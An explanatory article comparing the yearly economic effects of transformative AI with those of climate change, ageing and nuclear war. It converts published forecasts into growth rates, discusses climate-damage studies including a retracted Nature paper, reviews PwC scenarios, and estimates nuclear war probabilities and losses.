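# Would transformative AI change the economy faster than climate change, nuclear war or ageing?

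## What "faster economic change" means and how to measure it

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some researchers and AI executives expect very capable AI to raise economic growth to 10, 15 or 30 percent a year, while others expect a few percent. If the first group is right, AI would change the world economy faster than megatrends (large, long-lasting forces that act on the whole world economy) such as climate change and ageing. It might even change the economy as fast as a nuclear war, which is a risk rather than a trend. Comparing these effects requires a common measure, usually growth in gross domestic product.

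Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The GDP growth rate is the yearly percentage change in GDP, adjusted for inflation. GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population, is a rough guide to living standards. If GDP grows 3 percent while the population grows 1 percent, GDP per person grows only about 2 percent.

The growth record that AI would have to beat is steady. US GDP per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and a straight line fits the data remarkably well on a ratio scale (Jones, 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*). Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor all arrived during that period, but none permanently changed the growth rate. Technology can still raise growth temporarily. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) credits the spread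 of broadband with about one percentage point of extra US growth in the late 1990s.

The world economy grows faster, at about 3 percent a year, because population growth and catch-up by poorer countries add to growth. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, with the United States at 2.3 percent. Tamay Besiroglu, arguing in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that explosive growth is possible, points out that double-digit growth has happened many times, but as catch-up growth, when a poor country adopts what richer ones already use. AI would have to produce it in the richest countries, which have no richer countries to copy.

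The research organisation RAND splits growth in output per hour into better-qualified labour, more capital per worker, and a remainder, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP serves as the measure of technology and efficiency, although strictly its growth is whatever the other two items don't explain. In Jones's accounts for the United States since the 1950s, TFP contributed 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth in output per person, rising education and skills contributed 0.5, and a larger share of people in work contributed 0.2.

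Those components matter for the baseline, the path GDP would take without the force under study. The force's effect is the gap between that path and the actual one, and only the actual path can be observed. Baseline growth may not stay at 2 percent. Jones notes that schooling in the United States has nearly stopped rising, which would remove the half point it contributes to growth. Suppose the baseline therefore falls to 1.5 percent and AI lifts growth back to 2. AI then adds half a point a year, even though measured growth is unchanged.

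### Turning levels into yearly growth

Most people have better intuitions about how rich a society might become than about growth rates. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, therefore recommend starting with the level: decide how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth that this implies. If GDP ends up R times as large after n years, the yearly growth rate g is

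g = R^(1/n) − 1

Twice as rich in 15 years is 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year. Ten times as rich is 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
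| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The bottom row shows the threshold researchers use for explosive growth, 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the modern world average.

A popular shortcut divides 70 by the percentage growth rate to get the doubling time. It works well at 2 percent (35 years) and less well at the rates in dispute here. At 30 percent, it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6. It also underestimates growth rates when used in reverse. Something that doubles every two years grows 35 percent a year by the shortcut, but 41 percent with yearly compounding.

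A worse mistake is to confuse a level effect (how far GDP stands above or below its baseline at a given date) with a growth rate. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years, as summarized in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI growth extended*. The investment manager ARK Invest has called 7 percent annual real growth plausible, as Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* At that rate, the economy would double every decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts Goldman's estimate to 0.68 percent a year, adds it to a historical trend of 2.07 percent for ten years, and then lets growth return to the trend. After that, the economy stays 7 percent larger than it would have been but grows no faster.

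Timing also matters, because nobody expects growth to jump overnight. If the economy is to double within 15 years but grows at the usual 2 percent a year for the first five, it must grow 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten. For the tenfold rise over the same 15 years, it must grow almost 25 percent a year after the first five.

In these units, the forecasts differ widely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas quote both men and disagree with them. They think rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable guess. Harford cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to growth over the next few years. Some claims are too vague to convert to an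 annual rate. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to factor "economic doublings" into their picture of the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as 100 percent a year, which may well be what he meant, but two doublings over the decade would require only about 15 percent a year.

### Three choices that decide the answer

"Faster economic change" can mean faster growth or a larger change in either direction. If a war destroyed 30 percent of output in a year and an AI boom added 15 percent, the war would have changed the economy more, but AI would be the faster source of growth. Comparing only growth therefore favours AI, since nuclear war would not be expected to add any. Comparing the size of changes in either direction requires ranking losses alongside gains, and percentages distort that ranking when the changes are large. An economy that halves has lost 50 percent of its output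 but needs a gain of 100 percent to recover. The distortion hardly matters for effects of about a percentage point a year.

**Expected or conditional effect.** An event's conditional effect is the size of its effect if it happens. Its expected effect is that size multiplied by the event's probability. Suppose a disaster would cut output by 40 percent and has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year. Its conditional effect is minus 40 percent, and its expected effect is minus 0.4 percentage points a year. Both numbers are correct, so people can choose the one that supports their argument.

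The same goes for AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy lists Anthropic's published scenarios as growth of 2.4 percent a year ("modest"), 5.4 percent ("substantial") and 15.4 percent ("extreme"), each conditional on its own assumptions. With illustrative weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the average is 4.9 percent, and the extreme scenario contributes nearly a third of it. People who agree that explosive growth is unlikely can therefore disagree about the expected effect, depending on whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand. It would be a mistake to compare the 15.4 percent, which leaves out the scenario's probability, with a figure for nuclear war that has already been multiplied by its probability.

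**One year's peak or the average over decades.** If an economy grows 15 percent in one year of a decade and 2 percent in each of the others, its average growth is 3.2 percent a year. Moll has a bet on a single year's growth, over whether US GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent in any one year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the rise counts from the previous peak in GDP per person. Without that rule, an economy that shrank 10 percent in a slump and then grew 15 percent would qualify, even though it would be only 3.5 percent larger than before the slump.

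Sudden events rank higher when forces are compared by their worst single year than when they are compared by a 30-year average. A war does most of its damage at once, while a warming climate takes decades, so the two rankings could easily come out in opposite orders. The workable approach is to report each force's average yearly effect over the same period, show whether it is positive or negative, and give its probability separately. For forces such as war, where a single year can matter most, the report should also give the peak effect.

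### Definitions of transformative AI, and a circular argument

Definitions of "transformative AI" differ widely in how much change they require. From 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It found that most readers imagined a much smaller change, so it charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the Industrial Revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war. Open Philanthropy also said that AI's impact might be largely determined long before it occurs, as the Industrial Revolution's may have been by 1810.

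That definition specifies the size of the change but not its pace. A tenfold rise in output over a century requires an unremarkable 2.3 percent growth a year, while the same rise over 15 years requires 16.6 percent. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes a version that includes pace to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the original definition at Open Philanthropy. In that version, the transition happens over a much shorter time than the earlier revolutions.

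Other definitions set a numerical threshold. The definition in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, requires TFP growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The threshold depends on which average is used. Three to five times Jones's 1.3 percent is 3.9 to 6.5 percent a year. But Jones also reports that TFP in US private business has grown only 0.6 percent a year since 2003, and three to five times that is 1.8 to 3 percent. The low end of the second range is not far from the rate the United States sustained for half a century. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set a much higher threshold of 20 to 30 percent annual growth in world output, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*.

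Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow 20 to 30 percent a year. Climate change has no such effect, so transformative AI would, by definition, change the economy faster than climate change. This conclusion provides no information about AI. The uncertainty is about whether any AI will ever meet the definition. Awkwardly, the definition also implies that if growth stayed near 3 percent until 2100, no transformative AI would have existed by then, however capable AI had become.

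Several economists avoid this problem by describing the AI by what it can do and then asking what happens to growth. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", which their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* defines as millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) start from AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, and conclude that a roughly tenfold acceleration of growth is plausible. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from machines that can perform every task a human can, with robots for the physical ones. He thinks faster growth is distinctly possible, but expects the tasks that remain hard to automate to delay it.

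These starting points differ in substance. Geniuses in a data center, for example, cannot do physical work such as laying bricks. A usable description therefore has to cover which tasks the AI can do, at what cost, and whether firms actually use it for them, since an ability that nobody deploys adds nothing to GDP. It should also be checkable without growth figures. Moll and Imas, for instance, believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but doubt that double-digit growth will follow. Evidence could support or refute that view if transformative AI is defined by its abilities, whereas Cotra's definition would misrepresent it as a claim that transformative AI is not coming.

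### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for. In a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that the statistics systematically miss free digital services and improvements in the quality of personalised ones. For example, if someone uses a free chatbot to draft a letter that used to cost 200 dollars at a lawyer's office, they still get the letter, but GDP no longer records any spending on it.

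Jones (2023) examines whether this gap, created by free services from companies such as Google and Facebook, explains the weak productivity figures since 2003. In manufacturing, which economists usually regard as the best-measured part of the economy, the slowdown was even worse, with TFP growth falling from 1.6 percent a year to 0.4. This is good evidence that free services were not the main cause of the slowdown in those years, but it doesn't rule out a larger gap later if AI provides much more for free than search engines did.

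Health gains are harder to measure. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses Jones's 2026 work, raises the possibility that AI-based research might give the average person several more decades of healthy life. Most people would presumably value that more than a few points of growth, but GDP would count only the side effects, such as longer careers and different medical bills.

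GDP doesn't count deaths, only the output lost because of them, and GDP per person can fail to show even that loss. If a war killed a tenth of the population and destroyed a tenth of output, GDP per person would be unchanged, so any comparison that includes nuclear war needs total GDP and a separate count of deaths.

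## How to turn climate change and ageing into yearly effects on growth

Economists who study climate change almost always publish level effects for 2050 or 2100, while AI forecasters usually talk about growth per year. The formula for yearly growth converts losses as well as gains. For example, a loss of 20 percent after 50 years gives R = 0.8, or about minus 0.45 percentage points of growth a year.

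The arithmetic is easier than choosing which loss and how many years to use. Recent estimates of the economic loss from climate change by 2100 range from about 6 percent to more than 50 percent. The number of years depends on when the researchers start counting, which isn't always obvious, so choosing a single number for climate change requires knowing how they made their estimate.

### Adding up hazards or studying past temperatures

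One approach is to add up the damage hazard by hazard. *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up* (Baptista, Costa and Unsal) describes a 2026 model from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The model covers 927 regions in 186 countries and four hazards. Heat makes workers less productive, floods destroy firms' buildings and machines, changing growing conditions alter harvests, and rising seas take away land. The economists estimate these effects from detailed local data, then use the model to work out how they spread. For instance, a flooded factory raises costs for its customers elsewhere, and some workers leave the worst-hit places.

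Under current policies, they expect world GDP per person to be about 3 percent lower in 2050 and 6.3 percent lower in 2100 than if the climate had stayed as it was historically. With high emissions, they expect losses of 6 percent in 2050 and 18 percent in 2100. Shifts in trade and migration reduce the high-emissions loss in 2100 by only about 8 percent.

The model treats each hazard separately, so critics can check the estimates one at a time. But any hazard missing from the list counts as zero. The four hazards don't include storm winds or wildfires, and that omission probably makes the total too low.

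In the other approach, economists study how output changed when temperatures were unusually high in the past. They run a regression, a statistical fit of GDP on temperature, and apply the result to future warming. They don't need a list of hazards, because GDP should reflect all of them. But they have to separate the effect of temperature from everything else that affects GDP, and extend a pattern found in small fluctuations to much larger warming.

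### Local or global temperature

Most of these regressions use each country's own temperature. They usually also adjust for each year, which removes anything that affected all countries at once. Without this adjustment, economists might blame the weather for a worldwide recession. But the adjustment also removes any damage that a warmer planet does to all countries at the same time.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, use the average temperature of the whole planet instead. Their paper appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026, and its estimates are roughly ten times as large as earlier ones. They proceed in four steps:

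1. They predict each year's global temperature from temperatures at least two years earlier. The difference between the prediction and the actual temperature is a "shock", which might come from El Niño or a volcanic eruption. Typical shocks are 0.1 to 0.2 degrees Celsius.
2. They measure how GDP per person changes over the ten years after a shock. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a shock scaled up to one degree lowers GDP per person by 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent.
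3. They adjust for the fact that a shock partly fades, while climate change doesn't. Dividing the accumulated loss of output by the accumulated warming gives a loss of 22 percent for one degree of permanent warming. A longer record, covering 43 countries since 1860, gives 34 percent.
4. They put the estimated damage into a standard growth model, in which lower productivity also leads to less investment.

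When Bilal and Känzig apply the same method to local temperatures, they find that one degree of permanent warming lowers GDP by only about 3 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. So using global rather than local temperature accounts for most of the gap between their main estimate and earlier ones.

They argue that global temperature is a better guide to extreme weather than local temperature, because extreme weather depends heavily on the oceans. In their data, a one-degree global temperature shock goes with a fivefold rise in extreme heat and over 50 percent more extreme rainfall. Local shocks have much weaker links to both. Damage from extreme heat, drought, rain and wind adds up to roughly half of the estimated effect. The rest is unexplained, so other kinds of damage may be missing from the total, or the estimate may be too high.

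The planet has only one average temperature per year, so even data from 173 countries provide just 60 years of independent variation. If a few strong El Niños coincided with recessions, the regression could wrongly attribute the losses from those recessions to temperature. Bilal and Känzig's result holds up when they control for recessions, oil prices and interest rates, and when they leave out one year at a time. It is harder to test whether the result applies to much larger changes, since the biggest shocks in the record are about 0.3 degrees and their main scenario adds 2 degrees to the temperature of 2024. The real loss could be smaller because of adaptation, or larger because of tipping points in the climate.

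Owen and Schneider, in *Global or Local?*, object on more practical grounds that a single relationship between global temperature and GDP cannot show which regions or industries will suffer, which banks and investors need to know. They therefore prefer local estimates, but still treat Bilal and Känzig's result as part of the range of uncertainty. That seems right, because the objection limits what people can do with the estimate but doesn't show that the total is wrong.

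### Passing or lasting damage

Estimates also depend on how long the damage lasts. Suppose a year that is one degree warmer than usual reduces output by 1 percent. If the economy recovers fully after each warm year, permanent warming of one degree keeps output 1 percent lower than it would have been. If each warm year does permanent damage, the losses accumulate, and after 50 years output is almost 40 percent lower. Averaged over those 50 years, the same 1 percent effect therefore lowers annual growth by either 0.02 or 1 percentage point.

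Bilal and Känzig's model allows for either case. In a simplified yearly form, productivity Z in year t is

Z(t) = Z(0) × exp[ζ(0)T(t) + ζ(1)T(t−1) + ζ(2)T(t−2) + …]

Here T is the warming since the starting year, and ζ(s) is the effect of warmth from s years ago. If only ζ(0) differs from zero, a warm year does damage only in that year. If the ζ values shrink towards zero, the damage lasts for some years, and permanent warming eventually leaves output at a steady lower level. If the ζ values settle at a negative number, every warm year does permanent damage, and even slight permanent warming lowers growth forever.

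Bilal and Känzig assume that the damage fades, because they find no statistically significant evidence of a permanent effect on growth. Their high estimate therefore doesn't come from assuming that losses accumulate forever.

### The Uzbekistan error

In *The economic commitment of climate change* (Nature, 2024), Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tried to measure how long the damage lasts. They used economic data for regions within countries, and daily weather as well as yearly weather averages. They projected a 19 percent loss of income by mid-century. For 2100, they projected a 62 percent loss of world GDP, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

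Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, checked the result by removing one country at a time, the Daily Herald reported. Most removals barely changed the projection. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 62 to 23 percent in 2100 and from 19 to 6 percent in 2050, according to Kun.uz's *Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors* (2025). Uzbekistan produces a tiny share of world output, so its data should have had far less influence.

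PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which were converted with market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the data showed a huge jump in output between 1999 and 2000 that never happened.

The team corrected the data, added controls and allowed for neighbouring regions' tendency to have similar economic fortunes. Its new estimate for mid-century was 17 percent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. Christof Schötz, who had written a separate critique, told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between regions. Nature considered the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version.

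PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) describes the corrected figure of 17 percent as an average of regional losses weighted by population, so it is not the loss of world GDP. For example, a poor region might have 80 percent of the people and 20 percent of the output, and a rich region the rest. If the poor region loses 20 percent of its income and the rich one 5 percent, the population-weighted loss is 17 percent, but total output falls by only 8 percent. In this example, a comparison based on world GDP should use the 8 percent.

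The error also spread to other work. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had only just updated its climate scenarios with the study's results, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. Two reports that appear to agree may both have relied on the same study, so it helps to trace any climate figure back to the original estimate.

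### The conversion

The table converts the main estimates into yearly effects on growth. The first three rows use the OECD model's estimates, counted from 2025. The next two use Bilal and Känzig's estimates, counted from 2024, for a scenario where warming reaches 3 degrees above pre-industrial levels by 2100. The last two use the retracted study's figures for 2100, also counted from 2024.

| Estimate | Loss of output | Years | Percentage points a year |
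|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards added up, current policies | 3% by 2050 | 25 | −0.12 |
| Hazards added up, current policies | 6.3% by 2100 | 75 | −0.09 |
| Hazards added up, high emissions | 18% by 2100 | 75 | −0.26 |
| Global temperature | 28% by 2050 | 26 | −1.3 |
| Global temperature | 53% by 2100 | 76 | −1.0 |
| Retracted study, as published | 62% by 2100 | 76 | −1.3 |
| Retracted study, without Uzbekistan | 23% by 2100 | 76 | −0.3 |

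Bilal and Känzig's 95 percent confidence interval for the loss in 2100 is 29 to 77 percent, or roughly 0.5 to 1.9 points of growth a year. Owen and Schneider cite the same research for a loss of 45 percent at 3 degrees, or 0.8 points a year. When Bilal and Känzig's model uses local temperatures, the long-run loss is 9 percent. If all of that loss occurred by 2100, it would lower growth by about 0.12 points a year, close to the OECD estimate.

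The start date can change these results considerably. The OECD team compares the future with a world whose climate stayed at historical conditions, so part of the 3 percent loss may already have happened. If the loss began building in 2000, it would be spread over 50 years, and the yearly effect would be 0.06 points instead of 0.12.

Bilal and Känzig count only warming after 2024, which can lead to a different mistake. They calculate that by 2019 earlier warming had already cut world growth by as much as a third of its average rate, so recent growth figures already include a large climate effect. Suppose GDP per person has been growing 2 percent a year but would have grown 2.7 percent without warming. If future warming lowers growth by 1 point, that point should come off the 2.7 percent, which leaves 1.7 percent before counting any delayed damage from past warming. Subtracting it from the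 observed 2 percent gives 1 percent, which counts most of the existing damage twice.

### Checking climate estimates against actual growth

If the larger estimates of climate damage by 2100 are right, the effects should already be visible in growth figures. *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) tests this with old forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which drew on a great deal of economic information but did not systematically use climate projections. Adding an accurate estimate of climate damage to an old forecast should bring it closer to what actually happened.

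The researchers tried this with a range of published estimates, including Bilal and Känzig's, for five-year periods between 2011 and 2019. The best estimates reduced the average forecast error by at most 6 percent, partly because IMF forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so almost any estimate that predicts losses will improve them. The most severe estimates implied that GDP per person should have shrunk in several countries where it actually grew.

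Emmerling and colleagues combine the estimates that performed best and conclude that Europe's GDP in 2023 was about 1 percent lower than it would have been without any warming after 2010. That is about 0.08 percentage points a year over 13 years, much closer to the OECD figure than to Bilal and Känzig's. But this result covers only Europe, which is relatively cool, and Emmerling and colleagues say that poor short-term results do not necessarily invalidate long-term projections. Damage could also accelerate as the planet warms.

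A reasonable estimate is therefore that climate change lowers annual growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, with 1 point as a high case worth taking seriously. The choice between these figures matters most if AI's effect is small. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.1 points a year for AI is roughly equal in size to the low climate figure and a tenth of the high one. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, it would change the economy faster than climate change under any of these estimates.

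### Ageing

Ageing is easier to convert because it mainly affects the share of people who work. GDP per person equals output per worker multiplied by that share. If the share falls from 50 to 45 percent over 35 years and output per worker is unaffected, GDP per person ends up 10 percent lower than it would have been, which takes about 0.3 percentage points off annual growth.

The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2025* projected a slightly larger effect for OECD countries. If productivity keeps growing at its earlier pace, growth in GDP per person slows from 1.0 percent a year in 2006–19 to 0.6 percent in 2024–60. By 2060, this slowdown of 0.4 points a year would leave GDP per person about 13 percent lower than if growth had stayed at 1.0 percent. The slowdown is several times the climate effect in the OECD model for the same countries, a loss of 1.7 percent by 2050, or 0.07 points a year.

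The two figures have different baselines, though. The climate estimate compares a future with warming to one without, while the ageing estimate compares the future with the past, which may have been unusually favourable. In Jones's accounts for the United States, a rising share of people in work added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. If that share stopped rising, growth would slow by the same amount without anyone leaving the workforce.

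Ageing combined with low birth rates slows the growth of total GDP more than that of GDP per person, because a shrinking population slows total growth even if output per person is unaffected. Many long-range forecasts already include population projections, so subtracting the effect of ageing from them would count it twice. The OECD figure covers mostly rich countries, and the effect on the world as a whole is probably smaller for now because many poorer countries still have young populations.

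### AI and climate change in one model

*Envisioning three tomorrows* (2025), by the consulting firm PwC, combines AI and climate change in a single set of scenarios for 2035. Such a model could in principle spare readers these conversions, but it is more useful as an illustration of how the effects fit together than as evidence of their size.

A chart in PwC's *The leader's guide to value in motion* shows the calculation. World GDP grows 32.6 percent between 2023 and 2035 in the baseline. PwC subtracts 6.8 percentage points for physical climate damage, which leaves 25.8 percent. Each scenario then adds a gain from AI and subtracts the cost of "stranded assets", such as coal plants that close early because of the shift to cleaner energy.

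| Scenario | AI | Stranded assets | Growth, 2023–35 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline after climate damage | – | – | 25.8% | 1.9% |
| Trust-Based Transformation | +14.7 | −3.3 | 37.2% | 2.7% |
| Tense Transition | +7.7 | −2.4 | 31.1% | 2.3% |
| Turbulent Times | +0.8 | −1.7 | 24.9% | 1.9% |

Climate damage lowers yearly growth by about 0.45 percentage points, while AI raises it by 0.05 to 0.9 points. AI's effect is therefore larger than that of climate change in the best AI scenario, about the same size in the middle one and much smaller in the worst.

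PwC's headline figure for the best scenario is an expansion of 11 percent, from 132 trillion dollars to 144 trillion, but that increase is only 9 percent. The 11 probably comes from subtracting 25.8 from 37.2, which gives 11.4 percentage points, measured against the smaller GDP of 2023. The wording is also easy to misread as growth over time, when both amounts are for 2035. Growth from 2023 in the best scenario is the 37.2 percent in the table.

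The climate figure has a similar problem. PwC's *Australia poised to reap benefit through decade of AI driven growth* estimates that climate damage will make the world economy nearly 7 percent smaller in 2035. But its chart lowers growth from 32.6 to 25.8 percent, which makes the economy only 5 percent smaller, because 125.8 is 5 percent less than 132.6. A loss of 6.8 percent would have reduced growth to 23.6 percent.

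PwC's assumptions matter more than these slips, and they are in a separate technical document, *Value in motion*. PwC assumes that adopting AI raises productivity by 33 percent in the best scenario, 17 percent in the middle one and 1 percent in the worst, and that for every ten tasks AI takes over, people get twelve, ten or eight new ones, respectively. The scenarios therefore don't measure how much trust in AI is worth, because PwC decided that when it chose the inputs.

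To set its baseline, PwC took a standard growth projection and cut it by 20 percent to remove the AI progress that the projection might already include. It based the size of the cut on a publication from 2011, long before today's AI. If the 32.6 percent in the chart is what remained, the original projection was about 41 percent and the cut removed 8 points. The 7.7 points that the middle scenario adds for AI would then bring growth back to just below the original projection, though someone who saw only the chart would think that AI had raised growth above the usual forecast.

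PwC took its climate loss from the retracted Nature study. In December 2025, it added a note that it might revise the figure, but that this would not affect the relative size of the three scenarios. That is true because all three include the same climate loss, but a revision could greatly change the comparison between AI and climate change. If the loss shrank in the same proportion as the study's mid-century estimate, which fell from 19 to 6 percent when Uzbekistan was excluded, it would drop from 6.8 points to about 2. The yearly effect of climate change would then be about 0.14 points instead of 0.45, and AI's effect would be more than three times that of climate change even in the middle scenario.

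## How to put nuclear war on the same scale

Climate change and ageing take a little off growth every year. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but one could destroy much of the world's output within months. Its expected yearly loss therefore can't be estimated from past growth, and has to be calculated by multiplying the chance of a war in a given year by the share of GDP that the war would destroy.

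### From a forecast to a yearly probability

Forecasters usually give one probability for a whole period. If P is the chance of war within n years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance p is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. It asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year span by 2045. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good reasoning and accuracy. Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, so participants also had to predict the specialists' median answer. Scoring people on such predictions can work about as well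 as scoring them against the truth.

The table compares their results with those of older surveys. The 2024 forecasts cover about 21 years, and the other yearly figures come from Williams and colleagues.

| Event | Who answered | Median forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
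| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 401 members of the US public, 2024 | 10% | 0.50% |
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 specialists, 2024 | 5% | 0.24% |
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 12 experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.11% |
| At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.05% |

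Much of the spread arises because the surveys asked about different events. A single bomb would count as an attack in the 2005 survey, while the 2022 question required about 800 million deaths. But people also disagree widely about the same event. The middle half of the specialists surveyed in 2024 gave answers from 1 to 18.5 percent, which is 0.05 to 1 percent a year, a twentyfold range.

It is easy to get this step wrong by copying a percentage without the period it covers. Williams and colleagues report a 2015 poll of 50 security experts as 5 percent over 25 years in their text, but as 6.8 percent by 2030 in a table. The first works out to 0.2 percent a year, and they give the second as 0.45 percent a year.

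The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the annual chance is 0.24 percent rather than 1 percent. The world would have had an 82 percent chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without a nuclear war at the lower figure, and a 44 percent chance at the higher one. The record is strong evidence against an annual chance of about 5 percent, which would have left less than a 2 percent chance of getting this far. The superforecasters' past success is also limited evidence, because it comes mostly from questions about the next one to six months.

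The risk is also unlikely to be the same every year. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) cites President Kennedy's guess that the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, that crisis carried as much risk as about 165 years at the median rate from the 2024 specialists. Bunn also cites a 2022 US estimate of a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. A long-run average is still the right input for a comparison over decades, but it needs revising when a crisis begins. The median specialist in 2024 would have tripled the forecast after a deadly conflict between Russia and NATO, and roughly doubled it after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

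### What a war would destroy

The loss is harder to estimate than the probability. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes four possible wars, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, but it does no modelling of its own, leaves out radioactive fallout, and does not link any of them to a particular economic loss. One reason is that the economic models used for climate change assume people adjust gradually while markets stay near balance, whereas a nuclear war would disrupt trade, transport and labour markets all at once.

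Most estimates of direct destruction date from the Cold War and concern the United States. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) review them in *Global Nuclear Effects* and find that they differ widely. In 1973, the economists Dresch and Baum calculated that after a 500-megaton attack, equivalent to about 33,000 Hiroshima bombs, US output could recover to 80 percent of its previous level within nine years. In 1987, MIT researchers concluded that a much smaller attack on industries such as oil refining would starve most of the population and leave the survivors at a "near-medieval" standard of living for decades.

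The main question is whether the surviving factories could still get fuel, parts and money. Most of the optimistic studies assumed that markets, property rights and the legal system would keep working. The MIT team instead modelled how each industry depends on the others, so that losing the refineries stops the trucks, which in turn stops deliveries to other industries. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report for the US Congress, describes a similar sequence for the Soviet Union. Factories would use up their stocks and then close until new supplies arrived, transport would decline as fuel ran out, and many people would be too ill to work or busy caring for others. Output could therefore keep falling for months after the attack.

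The Second World War suggests that a devastated country could realistically lose half its GDP. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Japan's GDP roughly halved in 1945, and Germany's fell by about two thirds between 1944 and 1946. The effect on world GDP would be smaller. If the United States produces a quarter of world output and loses half of its own output, world GDP falls by 12.5 percent before any damage to trade. To halve world GDP, a war would have to devastate most of the large economies or cause a global famine.

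Nuclear war could cause famine because burning cities produce soot. If the fires are intense enough to carry the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can stay there for years. It would block sunlight, cool the land and disrupt growing seasons. For a small war that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper air, the National Academies cite average losses of 3 to 16 percent for the major crops over the first five years. Those figures leave out shortages of labour, fuel, fertiliser and seeds. A global war could produce 150 million tonnes of soot, and fish catches would also fall, by about 30 percent.

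The amount of soot that would reach the stratosphere is very uncertain, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided over the climate effects. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply. *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a post on the blog energyskeptic, reports other researchers' estimates of one to five billion deaths, or roughly 12 to 60 percent of humanity. World GDP might fall by a smaller percentage, because famine would hit poor countries hardest and they produce a small share of output.

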